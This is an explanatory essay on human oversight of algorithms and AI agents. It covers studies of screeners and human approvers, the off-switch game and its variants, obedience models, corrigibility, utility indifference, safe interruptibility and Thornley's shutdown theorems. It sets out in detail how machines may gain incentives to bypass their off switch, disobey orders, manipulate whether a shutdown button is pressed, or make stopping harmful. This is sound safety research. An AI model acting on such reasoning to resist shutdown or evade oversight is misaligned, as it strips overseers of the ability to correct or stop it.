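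Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, which distorted some scores, though often only slightly. These errors let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Screeners investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case or provided services in more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

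The screeners could still listen to the caller and look up the family's records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Screeners hired later might rely on it more, but the study could not test this.

The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working properly, while the screeners had to notice when one had gone wrong. People with an independent source of information seem much better suited to the second task, which is a reason to keep a human override even on a system that usually predicts better than its users.

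### People who supervise AI agents

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how well people supervise an agent that writes and runs code. In the experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands as they worked. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

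An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only 6 that the testers had refused, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

These figures cover only missed errors. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check or the testers refused in the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the check was better overall. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the check the default in its product. Even so, a catch rate of 5% is so low that asking people to approve every command looks like a poor safeguard.

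In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands but reject 39% of its plans. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may more often contain something to disagree with. Either way, a person who reads one plan is more likely to understand the task than someone who clicks through a hundred commands.

Experienced users tend to watch an agent work instead of approving each step. According to The Decoder, they let it run without individual approvals more often than new users do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic report, found that they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may be giving the agent harder work. The interruption rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't measure how many interruptions were justified.

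### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments have assumed that an algorithm is safe to use if an official can overrule it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

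Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The policies also cause harm by giving governments "a false sense of security" about faulty algorithms and by shifting the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who use it.

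In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if scores may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them.

One answer to Green is that people may have information the system lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did. Green would say that an agency should fix an algorithm that leaves out important information, or stop using it. But an agency can do this only for gaps it knows about, and the screeners reduced the damage from the county's database fault before anyone had discovered it.

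Oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses a disability benefit may reasonably want an official to listen and answer for the decision, even if the official makes as many mistakes as the machine. Green accepts that some decisions call for human judgement about individual circumstances. These are reasons to give people a hearing, but an agency shouldn't count the hearing as a safety check unless it has evidence that officials catch errors.

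Human review also does not guarantee fairness. The EDPS describes experiments in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

Green does not want governments to hand decisions over to algorithms. He proposes that agencies publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned oversight work, and that they get public approval before using either. This standard is sensible for decisions about individuals, which are his subject, but it matters less for an emergency stop on a conveyor, where the person pressing the button can often see the danger directly.

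### Helping people choose better

The EDPS suggests that organizations could ask reviewers to explain why they rejected a system's output. Others can learn from these explanations, but asking for them only after a rejection makes it easier to agree than to override. Recommendations already make agreement easier. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The advice probably changed the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by letting the judge cite the recommendation if the decision went wrong. An organization should therefore also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system.

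Holding people accountable for their decisions doesn't necessarily improve those decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Showing how uncertain a system is can direct attention to the decisions most likely to be wrong, but a confidence score can be wrong for the same reason as the decision. In Allegheny County, a score calculated from false zeros could have looked perfectly certain. Explanations can also mislead. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. It is safer to show the original records alongside the system's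 output. If there is time, people can also record their own judgement before seeing the system's, although this loses much of the time that automation saves.

Organizations can keep reviewers alert by planting known errors among the decisions they review. Airport software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. If a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day and the system errs once in 10,000, a real error would appear about once every 50 working days, but two planted errors a day would keep the reviewer in practice. After 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points. The organization also needs to include decisions it knows are correct, or it will reward people who reject everything. Planted errors can't show how people would respond to a kind of failure that nobody has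 imagined.

A more direct remedy is to allow overrides only where people do better than the system. In the original example, suppose the reviewer can speak to the applicant in 200 of the 1,000 cases:

| Cases | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a conversation | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| 800 without one | 20 | 13 | 85 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 95 |

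If the reviewer may overrule the system only after a conversation, there are 33 errors: 3 missed in cases with a conversation, 10 mistaken reversals and 20 in cases without one. That compares with 50 errors without a reviewer and 105 with unrestricted overrides.

The same rule would have caused harm in Allegheny County if it had covered the reports affected by the database fault. A reviewer who can't overrule a decision should still be able to send it to someone who can, and a sudden rise in such referrals should prompt a check of the system. Limiting who can override is harder than limiting which cases can be overridden. The study of bail judges suggests letting only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm, but a court would need years of decisions to identify them.

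### When a safety limit blocks the right command

Designers can also limit what a person's command can do, as in cars that block steering into a collision and airliners that prevent a stall. In Claude Code, organizations can set rules that the automatic check always enforces, even if a user asks for an exception. Anthropic says that a user who wants to send data outside the company, for example, has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

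Limits that block commands outright are useful against slips, but dangerous when the designer has misjudged the situation or a sensor is faulty. Suppose a drug pump refuses any rate above 20 millilitres an hour. This protects a patient whose nurse types 120 instead of 12, but harms one who urgently needs 40. If 10,000 commands include 20 such typing errors and 5 such emergencies, the limit blocks all 25. It does more good than harm only if blocking an emergency command is less than four times as harmful as letting a typing error through.

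With a softer limit, the nurse can use an unusual rate after confirming it. If nurses notice 12 of the 20 slips and confirm all 5 emergency doses, the softer limit prevents 8 fewer overdoses than the strict limit but also blocks 5 fewer emergency doses. The strict limit is then better only if blocking an emergency dose does less than 1.6 times as much harm as an overdose. But if nurses have to confirm rates too often, they may start to do so without reading, as users of coding agents seem to do.

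A strict limit therefore makes the most sense where legitimate exceptions are extremely rare, and it needs a way to override it that does not depend on the same sensor or software. The cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 were a poor override because they also disabled the pilots' electric trim. For the pump, a second nurse could check the dose and unlock a higher rate for that patient only.

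## The off-switch game

A person can overrule an AI agent's decision only if they learn of it before the agent carries it out. A capable agent may have some control over whether it can be overruled, because it chooses when to ask and might be able to disable its own off switch. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee.

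*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when a machine has reason not to disable its off switch.

### Three choices

The game has one person and one machine. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, where U can be positive or negative. Switching the machine off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine knows only how probable each value of U is. The machine moves first and tries to get the best result for the person.

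| The machine's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action worth U proceed, and let E stand for the average over the machine's beliefs. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. Without asking, the machine can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is higher. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

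Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −40. Acting at once gives −15 on average, and switching off gives 0. If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so waiting gives 5 on average and Δ is 5.

Now suppose the person judges correctly only 80% of the time. A good action goes ahead in 40% of all cases and a bad one in 10%, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 0. This is no better than switching off, so the incentive to wait has disappeared.

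A machine in this position loses nothing by turning itself off. The danger is greater when the action looks good on average. The second action in the table is equally likely to be worth +40 or −10.

| How often the person judges correctly | Value of waiting: +10 or −40 | Value of waiting: +40 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 15 |
| 70% | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| Best result without asking | 0, by switching off | 15, by acting at once |

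For both actions, the incentive disappears at 80%. Below that, a machine considering the first action switches itself off, while one considering the second bypasses the switch and acts.

### Why a perfect judge is worth asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem shows that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Δ equals the average benefit from good actions or the average harm the person prevents by stopping bad ones, whichever is smaller. For the first action, these are 5 and 20, so Δ is 5.

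This closely parallels a result about the value of information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Free information can't make a decision worse on average, because it either improves the choice or leaves it unchanged. In the game, the information is the person's response, which shows whether U is positive or negative.

A switch that trips at random gives the machine no such reason to wait. If a coin toss decided whether the second action went ahead, waiting would be worth only 7.5, half as much as acting. The machine benefits from leaving the switch alone only because the person's choice depends on whether the action is good.

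The machine's uncertainty about U is just as necessary. A machine that is certain of U can learn nothing from the person, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse than taking the action it already rates best.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

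where β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 0 they are always right, and as β grows their choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, they allow an action worth +10 about 73% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.3 for the first action, so the machine still has good reason to ask. The incentive disappears at a β of about 23, when the person allows 61% of the good actions and stops 85% of the bad ones.

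If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the person's approval rises as the action gets better. A correction means that the person reverses what the machine would have done if it had not asked. The first term grows when the machine is less certain or the person responds more sharply to what is at stake. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections happened at random. With a perfect judge and a mean of 10, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 20 increases Δ from about 0.8 to 4.0.

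At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and a toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. That is right for a toddler, but under the model, the machine has the same reason to bypass an adult it has wrongly judged incompetent. A car maker can decide in advance who gets a switch, whereas in the game the machine decides whether to let a person switch it off, using its own estimate of that person's competence.

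In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the bell curve and the formula for mistakes. They showed that the best choice always depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and how often the person judges correctly in each case. Waiting for the person's decision is better than acting at once if the harm the person prevents outweighs the benefit they block. It is better than switching off if the benefit they allow outweighs the harm they let through.

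Two people who are both right 75% of the time can therefore give opposite results. With the first action, waiting is worth 2.5 if the person is cautious and stops every bad action and half the good ones. It is worth −5 if the person is permissive and allows every good action and half the bad ones.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken person as someone trying to get the worst possible result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) criticizes this as counterintuitive. The arithmetic works either way, but it leaves out how the machine learns what people want. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person compares options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the machine estimates the person's tastes from the answers. They confirm that a machine has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about those tastes. Such comparisons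 can reveal which risotto someone prefers but not by how much, so they can't provide two of the five numbers, the sizes of the gain and the loss.

### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order at every step and may disobey it. The machine infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far. The paper proves that if the machine's model of the person is right, it never does worse on average than a machine that follows every order, and it does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

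Suppose a passenger has told a car to take the quiet road fifty times, then says "motorway". An obedient car takes the motorway, while a car that has learned the passenger's tastes treats the order as a slip and takes the quiet road. The second car is right if the passenger misspoke. But if the passenger is late for a flight and the car's model doesn't account for deadlines, the car disregards a sensible order.

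Milli and colleagues found in simulations that when a machine's model lacked some of the things the person cared about, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant factors to the model made the machine more obedient and did no lasting harm. They also tested a safeguard in which the machine obeys the first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed anyway. If it would have rejected many of them, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying.

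They advise erring on the side of obedience until machines have better models of people. This is sensible, since no designer can list everything that passengers care about. But even in the simulations where the machine had a correct model, it became less obedient as it learned more, increasingly following only the orders it would have chosen itself.

### When "no" might not mean no

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem requires both a competent person and a machine that is certain it will learn what the person really wants.

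In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she approves the booking, and a booking she approves is worth 45 on average. The gain is small because Rob is already fairly sure that she wants the booking.

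Now suppose the answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the phone line is bad or Alice is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Beyond that point, Rob does better by booking without asking.

The value of information gives a machine a reason to listen to a human, but not always to obey, and Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice and then deciding for itself. If ε is 2%, there is still a 16% chance that Alice wants the hotel after she says no. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose 5 if she doesn't, so Rob calculates that booking is worth about 2.8 and books the hotel anyway.

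Rob's incentive to ask depends on which answers are wrong as well as how many. In Neth's example, errors are equally likely however much Alice cares about the choice. If her errors instead followed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula with β = 1, she would answer wrongly about 1.4% of the time, but nearly always about hotels that made little difference to her. Rob's incentive to ask would fall only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48. Garbled messages therefore threaten deference more than hasty answers to trivial questions do, because they can reverse any answer, however important.

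Neth also points out that the result depends on Rob's starting beliefs. Part of the game's appeal is that designers don't have to specify exactly what people want. If signals can mislead, designers have to get the machine's starting beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Rob estimates that Alice would lose at most half a point if Rob skipped the question, but she could lose far more if Rob's beliefs are badly wrong. Russell's example is a machine whose plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange.

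Neth also objects that some machines may not value information at all. Good's proof assumes a decision-maker who maximizes the average result and is certain to update correctly on new evidence. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine that has any chance of updating wrongly is better off refusing free information in some situations. Those situations may be rare, so this objection seems less pressing than the one about misleading answers. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximizing an average result, so Good's theorem is a weak guide to how they will behave.

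### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that may delete a person's unwanted files. Only the person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

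| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The person and the assistant do better, with an average payoff of 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. This best strategy bypasses the person half the time, even though they make the best possible use of what they know.

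That strategy is best only according to the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues caution that such payoffs may leave out part of what people want. This person might object to any program that runs without permission, no matter what it deletes.

If the assistant could tell the person the code type, always waiting would again be a best strategy, worth 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that when one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone without loss.

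Smaller improvements in what the person can see can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. Showing the person the full number raises the average result from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then runs one of the two types of code without asking. Letting the assistant send a little more information can also reduce how often it asks. A designer who judges an interface by how often the assistant asks may therefore reject one that gives better results.

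### When asking has a cost

In all these versions, asking the person has no downside. If asking takes time that the person values at 6, waiting for a perfect judge on the +40 or −10 action is worth only 14, so the machine does better by acting at once for 15. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay by Freedman and Gleave, warns that such small changes can remove the machine's reason to defer.

Waiting for human approval can also put an agent at a disadvantage when other agents are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer to a human when acting alone still do so alongside others. If two companies' agents are bidding for the same shipment, the one that waits for approval may lose it to the one that doesn't.

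*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to long tasks in which asking and supervising both carry a penalty. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct the machine only if it asks while they are overseeing it. If it acts, they can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent systems that people can't practically interrupt.

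Under certain conditions, a machine that benefits from acting instead of asking provably cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the machine and the person the same reward. The result is then nearly trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. The hard part is including everything the person values in that reward.

Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to play the agent and one to play the person, on 114 simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked the person at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to ask selectively. But the experimenters had decided which steps were risky and set the penalties, and no human supervisor took part. A human supervisor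 might become less careful as requests accumulate, as Anthropic's testers did.

### What a designer has to get right

Making a machine as uncertain as possible is a poor way to make it defer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide.

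The person's competence is easier to check, for instance by planting proposals the designer knows are good or bad. Each proposal should include the facts its value depends on, such as the code type in the file example. For a serious action, the machine can repeat the person's answer back before relying on it, which would catch many garbled replies.

The original game has no move for a person who notices a problem that the machine didn't flag, though many overrides in factories and on trains begin this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds such a move. The person can send a shutdown command along with their preferences, and the machine has a separate option to block the command.

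It is risky to depend on a machine that complies only when its calculations favour complying. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, argues that a system should accept redirection even if its code contains errors. An error in the machine's beliefs about people may remove its reason to defer just when somebody needs to correct it. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests making shutdown depend on a much smaller part of the system, such as one verified module. This is the better basis for an emergency stop, but the machine's own incentive to ask is still useful for the many decisions that no person is watching.

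A designer also has to know the value of having the system off. The game sets this value at 0, but any constant known to both sides would work, because only the difference between acting and being off matters. Garber and colleagues' general model lets the value vary with the situation, though their file examples keep it at 0. Overman and Bayati give a limit on how much oversight can reduce performance, but when oversight shuts the system down, the limit holds only if shutting down is close to the best available action. If a system can do harm while switched off, as the parked train did at Nantes, a person who judges every proposed action correctly may still be wrong to switch it off.

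## Corrigibility and the condition that shutdown does no harm

In the off-switch game, the machine leaves its switch alone only while it calculates that doing so is the better choice. Some researchers want a stronger property called corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction or shutdown by its operators and does nothing to undermine either. But a system that always stops when told to is safe only if stopping does no harm, and researchers have paid much less attention to that condition.

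### Four criteria

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give four criteria. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

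A payments agent that started a second agent to write its emails would meet the last criterion only if the programmers could also correct and shut down the second agent.

Soares and colleagues want a system that has no reason to resist shutdown. They reject penalizing the system for blocking its shutdown button or deceiving people, because it would still have a reason to search for a way around the penalty. They point out that nobody would fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

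### Utility indifference

Suppose a system scores 100 for its work if nobody presses its shutdown button, and gets a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. If the shutdown score is 20, the system gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is 500, the system gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The two scores must be equal to remove both incentives, but a fixed shutdown score won't stay equal for long because the value of the work keeps changing.

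Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making a system indifferent to such an event, and Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the button. For each action a that the system might take beforehand, they add a correction to the shutdown score:

f(a) = E[work score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if somebody presses]

Here E is the average score the system expects after taking action a. The correction adds the score the system expected from continuing its work and subtracts the score it expected from shutting down. The action then has the same expected score whether or not anybody presses the button. The correction is already fixed when somebody presses the button, so the system still scores best by shutting down properly.

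The gap appears when the system has to use resources to keep its shutdown mechanism working. For example, a system managing a building site might have to write the software that controls the cranes.

| Crane software | Work score if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Correction | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
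| Brings the cranes to a safe halt | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The system writes the software that ignores the button, because this saves one point of work and the correction compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however little work it saves and however bad the failed shutdown is. An indifferent system will not give up anything to keep its shutdown working, so it fails the last of the four criteria.

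The correction can also reward the system for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values the plan at 10. A more capable system could similarly take a wild gamble after arranging for somebody to shut it down if the gamble fails.

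*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later method, causal indifference, that fixes the problem with the cranes. The system scores each plan once as if somebody will tell it to stop and once as if nobody will, and ignores its own influence on which happens. With equal weights, the software that ignores the button gets 100 − 1,000 = −900, and the safe software gets 99 + 0 = 99. But the method gives the system no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to stop it.

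### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions that cover the person as well as the system. They measure how good an outcome is for the person by its utility U, where 0 is neutral.

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person tells it to, along with any systems it has created.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, given what they know, letting it continue is worse on average than stopping it.
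- Caution: if the system stops, the person's average utility is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system is beneficial if all three hold, meaning that the person's average utility is at least 0. The proof goes through the situations the person might face. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the person gets the value of stopping. In every other situation, the outcome is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all situations gives

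E[U] ≥ E[U if the system stops] ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second is caution.

A vigilant person may still stop the system more often than necessary. The proof still works because a needless stop yields the value of stopping, which caution keeps at 0 or above on average. Caution therefore protects nervous or badly informed people, as long as their mistakes are needless stops and not missed ones.

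Without caution, the first inequality guarantees only that running the system is no worse than stopping it. A harmful system can meet this condition by making shutdown even more harmful. Suppose an agent runs a city's water network, and the staff who could work the pumps by hand leave over the years. The agent now runs the network so badly that continuing is worth −30, but stopping it is worth −60 because nobody else can keep the water flowing. A vigilant engineer therefore leaves it on. The agent has never disobeyed anyone, but the city would be better off if it had never installed the agent. Caution rules this case out because stopping is worth less than 0. The agent need not have planned this, since an organization can lose its backups through ordinary cost-cutting.

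The three conditions cover most of the earlier criteria, but they only partly rule out manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the benefits outweigh the harm. However, the conditions are easier to test because they concern what the system does, not what it intends.

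Carey and Everitt also use an example to show why it isn't enough for a system to work out for itself when to shut down. A chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The users get the right result, but they aren't in control, and anyone who just wants the chatbot to obey is worse off.

The main difficulty is that vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person. If designers could specify that completely, they could build a system that pursued it directly and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or training that favours small, reversible effects. They also note that switching a system off directly may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, or ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents.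 Ideally, a shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and hand control back responsibly. Software alone can rarely do this, so caution depends heavily on the safe states and handovers that engineers provide.

### A stop worth −25

The off-switch game shows what happens without caution. As before, a machine can take an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −40, but now the process it controls depends on the machine, so stopping is worth −25 instead of 0.

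| | Stopping is worth 0 | Stopping is worth −25 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −15 | −15 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | −25 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 5 | −7.5 |
| Incentive to wait | 5 | 7.5 |

The person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −40, for an average of (10 − 25) ÷ 2 = −7.5. Waiting is still the best of the machine's three choices, so it leaves the switch alone, and the person uses the switch perfectly. But the person loses 7.5 on average, so if not starting the system is worth 0, they would have done better not to start it. The incentive to wait has also grown, from 5 to 7.5, so a machine's deference is poor evidence that it is worth running.

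In this example, the system would break even if stopping were worth −10. Caution is therefore stricter than necessary here, since a system with a stop worth −6 would fail the condition but still gain 2 on average. But that gain depends on the action being good half the time, and a designer may have misjudged that probability. With caution, the person would not lose on average even if every run ended in a stop.

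Making the stop less harmful may be the easiest way to improve such a system. If a trained operator on standby raised the value of stopping from −25 to −5, the average would rise to 2.5, and the system would be worth running as long as the operator cost less than that each time.

People also have to know how much harm stopping the system does. Someone who thinks stopping is harmless will halt any action worth less than 0. If the action is worth −10 and stopping is worth −25, halting it makes the outcome worse by 15. Practice at judging the machine's proposals would not prevent this mistake, because the person judged the action correctly but did not know that stopping was worthwhile only for actions worth less than −25. A notice beside the switch could list what depends on the system and how long each thing can do without it.

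### How interruptions change what a system learns

Even when a stop is harmless, repeated stops can change the behaviour of a system that is still learning. A reinforcement learning system tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number its designers set. It may therefore learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, which is less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. If an interruption brought more reward than the work, the robot could learn to seek interruptions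 instead.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of its task. Pressing the button makes the robot follow different rules, for instance to stop moving. The robot must then learn in a way that does not count these forced actions against its normal ones.

Suppose the robot has just taken a step that brought no reward. Its best available next action is worth 10, but a person forces it to take one worth 2. It discounts future rewards by a tenth. Q-learning, a common method, values the step by the best available next action, at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes and values the step at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The robot therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it under Sarsa but not under Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen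 by itself.

The guarantee has a serious drawback, because a robot that people always interrupt in the same place may never learn what it could do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail sometimes during learning. In one version, a press can take effect with a probability of up to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works at most 90% of the time on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. This may be acceptable for bringing a robot in out of the rain, but ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work at all times. A learning robot therefore needs a separate emergency stop that always works, even if this biases what it learns.

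The robot also learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to leave its work in a condition where stopping is safe. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance at 2 a.m. every day, where the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. They also assume that the designers have set the right rewards. If a person keeps pulling the robot back from a ledge, the robot won't learn from this that the ledge is dangerous, so it has to learn that from the rewards.

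### Why useful systems tend to care about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved more general results about systems that can influence their own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first. A system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Thornley assumes that the system has consistent preferences, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

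Suppose the system values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 50% if the system leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it encourages a press. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average, interfering 9.4 and encouraging a press 4.6, so the system interferes. If it valued being shut down more than continuing, it would encourage a press. Under Thornley's assumptions, any preference between the two outcomes, however slight, leads the system to try to influence whether the button is pressed.

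Thornley also showed that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. For example, a useful assistant must rate a good report above a bad one. If it can rank every outcome, it can't rate both reports equal to being shut down, so in at least one case it has a reason to influence the button. Benavoli and colleagues describe a further result, that a system may accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later. In the example, interfering gains 2.4, so a system that valued later rewards as much as present ones would give up as much as 2.4 beforehand to be able to interfere.

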